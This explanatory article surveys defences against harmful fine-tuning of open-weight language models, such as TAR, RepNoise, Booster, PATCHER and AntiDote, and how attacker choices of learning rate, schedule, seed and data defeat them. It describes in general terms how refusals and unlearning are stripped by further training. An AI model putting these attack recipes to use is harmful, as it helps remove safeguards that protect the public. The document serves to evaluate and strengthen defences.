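# Can Any Defence Against Harmful Fine-Tuning Hold When the Attacker Chooses Every Hyper-Parameter?

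## An attacker who holds the weights and chooses how to train

An open-weight model is a language model, such as those in the Llama and Qwen families, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Before release, developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge from it, which researchers call unlearning. Both safeguards are stored in the weights, which anyone who has them can train further. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, is the ordinary way to adapt a model to a new job, but it also removes safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) largely removed the refusals of a Llama-2 chat model with at most 100 harmful examples. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples and less than $0.20 in fees were enough.

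Harmful fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model comply with harmful requests or regain dangerous knowledge. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have proposed dozens of defences against it. Most of these defences held in the experiments published with them, but it's much less clear that they would hold against a real attacker, who chooses the training settings that the experimenter could only guess at.

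### One update and the settings around it

Fine-tuning shows the model a prompt together with a target answer, measures how badly the model predicted that answer (the loss), and changes the weights slightly so that the loss falls. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up. One update moves each weight against its gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta_t)$$

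Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ updates, $(x_i, y_i)$ for a prompt and its target answer, $\ell$ for the loss, $b$ for the number of examples in the batch and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. A single weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 moves to 0.48 at a learning rate of 0.01, and to 0.30 at a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is reliable only near the current weights, so too long a step can overshoot and increase the loss. Enough overshooting ends in divergence, a failed run in which the model's predictions break down.

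The attacker sets nearly everything in that equation and several things outside it. These settings are hyper-parameters, meaning they are chosen rather than learned during training.

- The learning rate fixes how far the weights travel per update. A larger one carries the model farther from the released weights and possibly out of the region where a defence has any effect, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, point out.
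- The schedule varies the learning rate over the run. A common schedule opens with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero, and then lets it decay along a cosine curve. Warm-up keeps the first steps small, which matters if the first gradients are huge.
- The optimiser turns gradients into steps. The equation above is plain gradient descent. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's recent average gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight with tiny but consistent gradients moves about as far as a weight with large ones. (A defence that merely shrinks all the gradients should therefore lose much of its force against AdamW.)
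- The batch size sets how many examples each update averages over. Larger batches give a steadier direction at more compute per step.
- The number of steps sets how long training goes on.
- The adapter rank applies when the attacker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.
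- The data mix covers which examples the attacker uses, how many, what share of them is harmful, and how the prompts are formatted.
- The random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, chiefly the order in which the examples arrive and the starting values of an adapter. Two runs that differ only in their seed end at different weights.

A recipe is one complete set of these choices. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, attacked six defences by training LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful examples in batches of eight. Each run made three passes through the data, with 1,125 updates per pass and 3,375 in total, and the learning rate rose for the first 337. They tried three peak learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, so they tested each defended model against three recipes. If each of the eight settings above had only five plausible values, there would be $5^8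 = 390{,}625$ possible recipes.

### The defender moves first

The defender acts once, before release. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that after this the weights are fixed, and the monitoring, content filters and access controls that protect a hosted model no longer apply. (Fine-tuning services, where the provider runs the training itself, are a different setting.) The attacker downloads the model, examines it, and chooses a training recipe in response. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a defender can't win by training for longer, because the attacker picks the length of the attack afterwards.

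Moving second brings other advantages. The attacker can read the paper describing the defence and design an attack around it, so Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, ask defenders to write such adaptive attacks themselves and to be open about the conditions under which their defences break. The attacker's data can also differ from the defender's. The attacker can retry too, because a failed run uses some compute but nobody else sees it, and the next run starts from a fresh copy of the released weights.

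The attacker can also change the weights from which training starts. Li and colleagues describe a way to do this in the attention layers of an image-generating model, by multiplying two of a layer's four weight matrices by some factor $c$ and dividing the other two by $c$. The factors cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same, but a LoRA update of a given size now acts $c$ times more strongly through two of the matrices and $c$ times more weakly through the others. A defence tuned to the geometry around the original weights then has to withstand training that starts from different ones.

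The attacker is assumed to lack the money to train a comparable model from scratch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) excludes attackers willing to spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, since they could train their own model without safeguards. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which studies releases where the provider locks a small part of the weights, considers only low-budget attackers for the same reason. This restriction seems right, and it means that every claim about durability must state the attacker's budget, because an attacker with an unlimited budget provably wins.

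### Measuring harm

For models that are supposed to refuse, a common yardstick is StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it because many earlier evaluations counted any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, gibberish included. The benchmark has 313 forbidden requests and an automated judge, itself a language model. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

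$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 gets $(0.75 + 0.5)/2$, or about 0.63. Refusals and incoherent answers both get 0.

Much of the data for attacks comes from *BeaverTails*, which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) published to help make models safer. It has safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs (99,734 of them distinct) across 14 categories of harm, and annotators marked about 55% of the pairs unsafe. An attacker trains on the unsafe ones. The answers are mostly short and come from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, so training on them presumably does more to make a model comply than to teach it anything dangerous.

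Dangerous knowledge needs a different test, such as the one in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology (WMDP-Bio), chemistry and cybersecurity that are close to hazardous knowledge without containing it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a model that has unlearned this knowledge should stay near that level after an attack. *The WMDP Benchmark* treats a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. A high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

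The first half of that reading has a hole in it. Qi and colleagues tested an early release of a model that Tamirisa and colleagues had defended with their method, TAR. It scored about 25% in the standard question format. Wrapped in the model's own chat format, with people or GPT-4o reading the chosen option out of the full reply, the same questions gave more than 45%. Nobody had trained the model any further. (A later release did not show this jump.)

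### Durability within a budget

Write $\theta$ for the released weights, $r$ for a recipe and $r(\theta)$ for the model that comes out of the attack. Let $H$ be a harmfulness score such as StrongREJECT and $C$ a score for general capability. For a budget $B$ and a tolerated capability loss $\varepsilon$, the worst the attacker can do is

$$D(\theta; B, \varepsilon) = \max_{r:\ \text{cost}(r) \le B} H(r(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(r(\theta)) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, C(\theta)$$

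The safeguard is durable at budget $B$ if $D$ does not exceed a threshold $\phi$, the most harmfulness the defender will accept. The threshold comes from Rosati and colleagues, who measure the budget in training steps. They call resistance strong if no number of steps takes the model past $\phi$, and weak if getting past it takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. They suggest setting $\phi$ to the harmfulness of the safeguarded model before any attack, which is a demanding standard.

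The maximum slightly overstates the threat, because it leaves out the failed runs a real attacker goes through before finding the best recipe within budget. Forty runs of 1,000 steps are a 40,000-step attack, so a sensible budget counts attempts as well as compute, data and time.

Results change a lot without the capability condition. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings per attack and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. When they let the search ignore capability, the winning full fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. The model looked very harmful by the safety metric, but it would have been little use to anyone planning something difficult. StrongREJECT gives nonsense a zero, but a badly damaged model can still answer some of the test's requests, because Souly and colleagues deliberately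 chose ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

Hossain and colleagues therefore allow a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro. This limit is a convention, and raising it to 20% gave higher harmfulness scores, with especially large jumps for two of the small Qwen models. They grant that some attackers might tolerate more damage. This condition also means that a defence can hold even when the harmful training succeeds, as long as every successful recipe the attacker has the resources to run damages the model beyond the limit.

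The defence must also preserve the model's capabilities. Overwriting the weights with random noise would make the safeguard perfectly tamper-resistant, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, but the model would be worthless. Real defences can also reduce capability, though less severely. Hossain and colleagues measured a Llama-3 model defended with TAR at roughly 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Since $D$ measures the attacker's losses from the released model, defenders should report damage this large next to $D$. Honest users should also still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless tasks, a requirement that Rosati and colleagues treat as optional. Users who can't will have their own reasons to undo the defence.

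### Accidents and attacks

People also remove safeguards without meaning to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly, with no harmful content, and the models still became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after a deliberate attack. They also removed most of the refusals by fine-tuning on ten examples that contained nothing overtly toxic but trained the model to put obedience first. Because accidents and attacks can both involve data that looks harmless, the difference between them is intent.

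Accidental loss concerns the average of $H$ over the recipes that ordinary users pick, and deliberate removal concerns the maximum. A defence can improve the average without changing the maximum. *TamperBench* provides an example in CRL, a defence that retrains a model's internal representations of harmful content. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CRL cut the average StrongREJECT score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious fine-tuning the average was 0.85 with or without the defence. Protection against accidents is no evidence of protection against a deliberate attacker, though Qi and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that it is worth having, provided that developers say this is what they are offering.

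### What a successful test supports

"The defence resisted fine-tuning" can mean that it held against one recipe, that it held against a tested range of recipes, or that it holds against every recipe within a budget. Only the third is a claim about $D$, and readers tend to assume it when the experiments support only the first or second.

Published claims mostly concern the hyper-parameter ranges that were tested. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, varying the learning rate, schedule, optimiser and batch size, and claim that it resists hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. (An earlier version of the paper, which Qi and colleagues quote, claimed 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps.) *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a defence called BECON over several learning rates and training lengths, and concludes that it slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing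 it, a modest claim that fits this evidence.

Every recipe that someone tries, and that meets the capability condition, gives a lower bound on $D$. Searching 40 settings gives a better lower bound than trying one, but no number of failed attacks can prove that a defence holds throughout the budget, though one successful attack can refute it. Proving that it holds takes an upper bound, meaning a proof or at least a good reason to think that the untried recipes do no better than the tried ones. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend seeking theoretical guarantees. They also recommend sweeping the learning rate from a value too low for the model to learn anything up to one high enough to ruin it. This goes some way towards covering a single setting, because nothing useful to the attacker should lie beyond either end. But the best learning rate for one batch size or adapter rank may be wrong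 for another, so sweeping each setting in turn can miss the combination that works.

Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing from the way safes are certified. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a stated set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or a longer attack. A rating for an open-weight model could likewise specify the permitted kinds of training, the compute and the number of attempts. The number of attempts would need more care than it does for safes, because a burglar gets one safe and a limited time alone with it, whereas the holder of the weights can make as many copies as their storage allows.

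## How defences represent the attacker they expect

Training a model to resist attacks requires an attack to train against. Computing $D$, the worst outcome over every recipe the attacker has the resources to run, would mean completing thousands of fine-tuning runs before each small change to the weights. Every method therefore uses a substitute that takes less compute, such as a disturbance of limited size or a single short attack. How much the finished model resists depends a lot on how well this substitute matches a real attack.

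Zloczower and colleagues compared the stand-ins for the attacker in fifteen published defences. Twelve are anchoring defences, which try to stop training from making the model harmful, and three are self-destruction defences, which try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. The anchoring methods look quite different, but their training objectives reduce to three forms, and at least one method combines two of them.

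Each form builds on an ordinary alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$. The safety loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ is low when the model assigns high probability to refusals of harmful prompts, and the capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when it assigns high probability to good answers to ordinary prompts. A third loss, the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$, is low when the model assigns high probability to answers that fulfil harmful requests. The attacker trains to lower $\mathcal{L}_h$, and an anchoring defence tries to keep it high.

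### Three training objectives

Vaccine and VAA train the model to stay safe while something disturbs it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

The disturbance $\delta$ is a change to the weights $\theta$ or to the activations, the signals that pass between the model's layers. The defender considers a set $\Delta$ of disturbances of limited size, and the maximum is taken at the one that hurts alignment most. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the undisturbed model's capability counts.

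Vaccine disturbs the activations at every layer, because harmful fine-tuning makes them drift and the defender wants refusals to survive the drift. VAA first does a trial run of harmful fine-tuning to find which safety examples the model forgets and which it keeps. It then trains on both groups while disturbing the weights, with more emphasis on whichever group the model currently handles worse.

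This objective represents the attacker only by a limit on the size of the weight displacement, with no data, learning rate or number of steps. Every fine-tuning recipe displaces the weights, so a model that stayed safe under all displacements up to a certain distance would be safe from any recipe that stopped within that distance. But the distance can't be large, because the defender usually starts from a model $\theta_0$ that answers harmful requests. Returning to $\theta_0$ is itself a displacement, so the safe distance must be shorter than the distance the defence moved the weights. Defenders also find the maximum only approximately, typically with one or a few gradient steps, so safety isn't guaranteed even inside $\Delta$.

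RepNoise goes after the information that harmful training would use:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h) - \beta \mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{D}_h$ is the defender's set of harmful examples, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are coefficients. The minus sign makes training increase the loss on these examples. The term $R_{\text{purge}}$ measures how much structure remains in the activations on harmful examples. In RepNoise it is a statistical distance, at each layer, between those activations and Gaussian noise. The reasoning is that the gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the incoming activations and a backpropagated error signal, so if the activations are noise, the gradient gives an attacker little useful direction.

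This objective assumes an attacker who depends on the features present at release. But further training can also build features, and the defender has erased only those that appeared on $\mathcal{D}_h$. The loss doesn't measure how quickly an attacker can rebuild the erased features, so this has to be tested empirically.

Booster, MLAC and TAR rehearse an attack and train on the result:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h)$$

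SimAttack is a simulated attack on harmful data, $\theta'$ is the set of weights it produces, and $R$ is a penalty for whatever the defender doesn't want to see there. (A penalty that is low when $\theta'$ is useless turns the same formula into a self-destruction defence.)

Booster's simulated attack is one step long. If $g$ is the gradient of the harmful loss and $s$ the length of the step, Booster penalises the drop in harmful loss that the step achieves:

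$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta - s\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right) \approx s\,\lVert g \rVert$$

To a first approximation, Booster shrinks the harmful gradient at the released weights. An attacker using plain gradient descent would start slowly, but AdamW rescales small gradients, and the penalty doesn't constrain the gradient a hundred steps later. MLAC instead simulates $K$ harmful steps by an adversary that improves during training, and keeps the harmful loss high on average over all of them.

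### TAR step by step

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in some versions to suppress hazardous knowledge and in another to protect refusals. The version for biology works like this:

1. The defender installs an ordinary safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues used one they call Random Mapping, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards fixed random vectors, one for each token, while ordinary training preserves its performance on other text.
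2. The defender copies the weights and attacks the copy, fine-tuning it for 64 steps with settings drawn from a short list. This is the inner loop.
3. At regular points along that path, the defender measures a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text kept out of the simulated attack.
4. The defender discards the attacked copy and updates the original weights. This is the outer loop, which runs 750 times.

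The outer update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, g_{\text{retain}})$$

The vector $g_{\text{TR}}$ is the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss, averaged over the measured points. The vector $g_{\text{retain}}$ is the gradient of a loss that preserves ordinary ability, partly by keeping the activations on harmless text close to their original values. For biology, the weights $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ were 4 and 1, and the outer learning rate $\eta$ was 0.00002.

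Both the safeguard and the simulated attacks matter. Random Mapping alone reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 27%, but the attacks then raised it to 62% on average. Adversarial training alone held the average after attack to about 36%, but left accuracy at 47% before any attack. Using both gave 28% before attack and 35% after.

Tamirisa and colleagues first tried using the negative of the attacker's own loss as the tamper-resistance loss, so that the defender would gain whenever the attacker did badly. The model learned to make the attacker's loss explode, but only for the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the loss fell again and stayed low. They then switched to rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, entropy peaks at $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, when every token is equally likely.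 With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any step of the attack. For refusals they used a preference loss instead, which is low if the attacked model still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer.

The outer update also involves a shortcut. Write the attacked weights as $\theta' = \theta + u(\theta)$, where $u$ is the displacement the attack causes. The exact gradient of the loss after the attack is

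$$\left(I + \frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. TAR drops the term $\partial u / \partial \theta$, which would be extremely expensive to compute for a model with billions of weights. Dropping it amounts to assuming that the attacker would move the same distance in the same direction from the updated weights. But a real attacker would follow the new gradients, so the defender is always training against a slightly outdated attack.

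### What TAR trained against and what it held out

Tamirisa and colleagues used six simulated attacks for the biology version, combining three arrangements of data with two learning rates. They tested the result against 26 attacks.

| Setting | Simulated during training | Used in testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 64 | 500 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 and 0.00004 | The same two, and 0.000002 |
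| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW, a schedule-free AdamW, Adadelta, gradient descent with Nesterov momentum |
| Schedule | No warm-up | No warm-up, 30 steps of warm-up, or periodic restarts |
| Batch size | 64 | 32, 64 and 128 |
| Weights trained | All | All, or a rank-16 LoRA adapter |
| Data | Two biology sets, and harmless text followed by one of them | One of the biology sets, harmless text, a sequence of both, and an unseen biology set |

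Three of the optimisers, both of the more complicated schedules, LoRA, two batch sizes and one dataset were new to TAR. But most of the test attacks changed a single setting in a default recipe and kept a learning rate that TAR had been trained against. Some of the attacks were also not independent of TAR's development, because Tamirisa and colleagues added them after finding that they broke earlier versions.

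Across the 26 attacks, the TAR-defended model averaged 35% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, against 65% for a model defended with RMU, an unlearning method that does not simulate attacks, and 70.5% for the undefended model. The 35% is an average, and an attacker would keep the best run. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance varied for LoRA attacks and for some learning rates outside the training range. When hazardous knowledge stayed low, the attacked model's general accuracy was also low, so part of TAR's resistance probably resembles self-destruction.

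The refusal version was less effective. It was trained against 64-step attacks at three learning rates, from 0.000002 to 0.00004. After five test attacks with a different dataset, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

### How far an attack travels

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the defence has put the model on a plateau where the gradient $g$ is constant, and the attacker uses plain gradient descent. After $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the weights have moved by $\eta T g$. A defender who simulates 50 steps at a rate of 0.00001 covers $0.0005g$. An attacker who takes 1,000 steps at 0.0001 covers $0.1g$, so the defender has checked only the first 0.5% of the attacker's path.

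By the same measure, TAR's 500-step test attacks went about eight times as far as its simulated attacks at the same learning rate. The tests did go beyond the simulated attacks, but by much less than a factor of 200.

This estimate leaves out several things, some of which help the attacker and others the defender. Real gradients change direction from batch to batch. If every step pointed in an independent random direction, distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the factor of 200 would shrink to $10 \times \sqrt{20}$, or about 45. Real training lies somewhere between these extremes because harmful examples pull in a shared direction. A warm-up followed by a cosine decay to zero also roughly halves the average learning rate, and therefore the distance.

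With AdamW the ratio is still 200, but a flatter plateau no longer slows the attacker down.

Curvature helps the defender. The illustration assumes that a learning rate of 0.0001 is usable, which is true on a perfectly flat plateau. If the loss curves sharply, steps of that size overshoot and training may diverge, so the attacker has to use a lower rate and more steps.

The plateau in the attacker's loss can last longer than the simulated attacks did. In one test, Tamirisa and colleagues attacked a TAR model for 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.00002, nearly 16 times the length of the simulated attacks. The attacker's loss never fell below 7, whereas the same attack on a model defended with LLMU, another unlearning method, took under 20 steps to reach the range where hazardous knowledge returns. Other runs that differed only in the order of the data were less reliable after about 500 steps. A defence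 may therefore hold for some way beyond the distance the defender checked.

### The case for simulating more

If the problem is the gap between the simulated attack and the real one, the obvious remedy is to simulate longer and more varied attacks, and decent evidence suggests this helps. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase made the plateau higher and longer.

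Simulating a wider variety of attacks also helped. An earlier version of TAR was vulnerable to attacks that trained on harmless and hazardous text in sequence. Two such test attacks brought WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7% on average. Adding a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulated set cut that to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two attacks account for only about 2.2 points of that 9.7-point fall ($2 \times 29 / 26$). Accuracy after the other 24 must have fallen by about 8 points on average, so training against one new attack apparently gave some protection against others.

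The main obstacle to simulating longer attacks is compute. With one 64-step path per outer update, TAR already needs 48,000 simulated attack steps for its 750 updates. Using 1,000-step paths would raise that to 750,000.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, a method that needs less compute. It simulates a 300-step attack, records the total displacement of the weights, and then trains the model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without that displacement added. Running this cycle 15 times takes 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defensive updates. PATCHER makes explicit the assumption behind TAR's shortcut, that an attack found at one set of weights remains a good attack after hundreds of updates. The assumption held fairly well. On one benchmark, reusing a displacement for 500 updates instead of 200 raised the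 success rate of harmful requests after a test attack only from 8.8% to 11.0%, though 1,000 updates raised it to 18.2%.

The argument for longer simulations comes with a bound. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error of the defender's training gradient, compared with the exact gradient for the attack that actually happens. Then, for a small enough learning rate,

$$\sigma \le \eta\, G M_+\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}) + \eta\, M_- T_{\text{test}} + O(\eta^2)$$

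Here $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulation shrinks the first term. The second term comes from dropping $\partial u / \partial \theta$ and remains even when the two attacks have the same number of steps.

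In the experiments, performance improved quickly as the simulation grew from 50 steps to 300, and then levelled off. The bound predicts an improvement but explains little of its size. Against the default test attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 reduces the mismatch $T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}$ from 1,950 to 1,700, or 13%. Something else must explain most of the improvement, perhaps that very short attacks don't yet move in the direction that longer ones take.

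The bound also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the defender. PATCHER's default test attack used the same learning rate, 0.00001. When the attack data came from BeaverTails, as in the simulation, harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark succeeded 18% of the time with PATCHER and 56% with ordinary safety training. When the data came from another collection, Toxic-DPO, they succeeded 71% of the time with PATCHER and 76% with ordinary safety training, so PATCHER's advantage shrank from 38 percentage points to 5.

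### AntiDote and the search for a general attacker

AntiDote tries to avoid choosing a recipe at all. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, state the defender's problem as

$$\min_\theta \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

where $A$ is any fine-tuning strategy in the set of all strategies $\mathcal{A}$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is high if the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and $\epsilon$ is the capability loss the defender will tolerate. This is close to the definition of $D$, with two differences. The capability condition applies to the released model and not to the attacked one, and the attacker's budget is unlimited, which makes the problem impossible to solve as written.

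Sanyal and colleagues can't compute the maximum either, so they train a second network to approximate it. This hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output is a set of weights for another network, reads the model's activations on a harmful prompt and produces a LoRA patch in one pass. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the defended model stays fixed while the hypernetwork learns to write patches that make it prefer harmful answers. In the other, the hypernetwork stays fixed while the model learns to prefer refusals with the patch applied. A separate loss, computed with the patch removed, preserves ordinary ability. (Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote with the bounded-disturbance methods in their table and discuss it with the simulated attacks in their text, and it does have features of both.)

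This design is appealing because a patch has no learning rate, optimiser or number of steps. It represents the result of an attack, whatever training settings produced it, and it adapts as the defence improves. The design's limits come from the hypernetwork, which generates only low-rank patches, so the weight changes from full fine-tuning may look quite different. The hypernetwork also generates a new patch for each prompt, while fine-tuning produces one set of weights that has to work for all of them. And the model is exposed only to the patches this hypernetwork learns to generate, which may not include the worst ones.

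AntiDote's published results are strong. After fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful, a Llama-3.1-8B model defended with AntiDote gave unsafe outputs on 5.9% of test prompts, compared with 8.8% for Booster, 28.5% for TAR and 38.1% for ordinary safety training. The results were similar on ten models with up to 27 billion parameters.

It is hard to tell how much of $D$ these tests cover, because Sanyal and colleagues do not give the test attack's learning rate, optimiser or number of steps in their conference paper. They also report resistance to 52 red-teaming attacks, but in the longer version of the paper, the first 37 belong to categories such as persuasive wording, disguised text and automated prompt search, which do not change the weights. In the longer version, raising the share of harmful data from 5% to 20% increased unsafe outputs from 4.5% to 20.1% on a Qwen-2.5-7B model. The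 conference paper gives 6.9% for the same model at the 20% share, so the absolute numbers need some caution, but the steep rise suggests that an attacker using only harmful data would do considerably better.

### Should resistance carry over to unseen recipes?

A defence trained against some attack settings will probably give some protection against others, because the attacks start from the same weights and follow gradients of similar losses, so their early paths should overlap. Two results are consistent with this: TAR resisted 500-step attacks after training on 64 steps, and the effect of patching one attack spilled over to the other 24.

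A defence seems more likely to be limited the more an attacker's recipe differs in kind from the simulated ones. Training rewards the model for its behaviour at the simulated points, and a model can satisfy that objective too narrowly. TAR's first loss failed because it blocked only the first few steps of fine-tuning and left later ones open, even though the simulation included them. The objective doesn't cover steps outside the simulation. TAR's uneven results against LoRA, after training only against full fine-tuning, fit this explanation, as do PATCHER's weak results on Toxic-DPO.

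Another hint is that Booster performed very differently in the two 2026 papers, although both attacked it with data that was 20% harmful. In the tests by Sanyal and colleagues, it cut unsafe outputs on Llama-3.1-8B from 38.1% to 8.8%. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* used 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that Booster made no difference on AdvBench, with 57.4% against 56.0% for ordinary safety training. TAR did better than ordinary safety training in one paper and far worse in the other. The models, scoring and implementations differ, and people testing a rival's method may not tune it as carefully as their own, so the fine-tuning recipe can't explain the whole gap. Still, a defence that resisted fine-tuning in general shouldn't work well in one of these tests and fail in the other.

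Broader training could probably close the gap more fully for some settings than for others. A defender could sample the whole useful range of learning rates, at least for a given optimiser and batch size. Only the attacker's budget limits the number of steps, so any simulated attack may be too short. Data is harder still to cover, because the defender can't list the datasets that attackers will assemble after release and can only hope that harmful datasets are similar enough for one to stand in for another.

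Learning rate should therefore be one of the easiest attacker choices to cover. But in TAR's simulated attacks for biology, the highest learning rate was only twice the lowest. The tests used rates as low as a tenth of that lowest rate, but none above the highest.

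## Learning rate, schedule and random seed

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise and TAR, using the defended models released by each method's developers. They chose these two because both came with a clear description of the attacker and of the conditions under which the defence fails. Both defences failed against fine-tuning attacks that stayed close to those in the original papers but changed details such as the order of the training examples or the shape of the learning-rate schedule.

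The RepNoise paper reported that a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat model still refused over 90% of its harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs. Its main tests used learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.00008, and it acknowledged that high rates could break the defence. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

### Five runs instead of one

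Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with its developers' own code, data, hyper-parameters and scoring. That code presented the training examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely next token, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so the original result was genuine. But at learning rates of 0.00006 and 0.00008, the most harmful run scored almost as high as the same attack on the undefended Llama-2 model.

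The results for TAR were similar. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the TAR paper, each with 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, on a model that started near 25% on WMDP-Bio. According to the TAR paper, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds, and the best run of each passed 60%. The original Llama model, without TAR, scored about 71%.

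TAR's code requested shuffling, but a data-loading library overrode the seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that, as a result, their tests used only data orders that had already appeared in the simulated attacks during training. The model's resistance carried over only partly to new orders.

If a recipe succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

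$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attack that works one time in five will succeed at least once in five runs 67% of the time, and at least once in ten runs about 89% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). The attacker can test each model and keep the best. An evaluator who runs the same attack once will see the defence hold 80% of the time. Averaging over several runs doesn't help much, because four runs at 25% and one at 60% average 32%, which makes the defence look fairly successful.

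Running more seeds strengthens the evaluator's evidence only slowly. After five failed runs in a row, the attack's success rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failed runs, and even at 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator will therefore struggle to rule out success by a patient attacker through repeated testing without also understanding why the runs failed.

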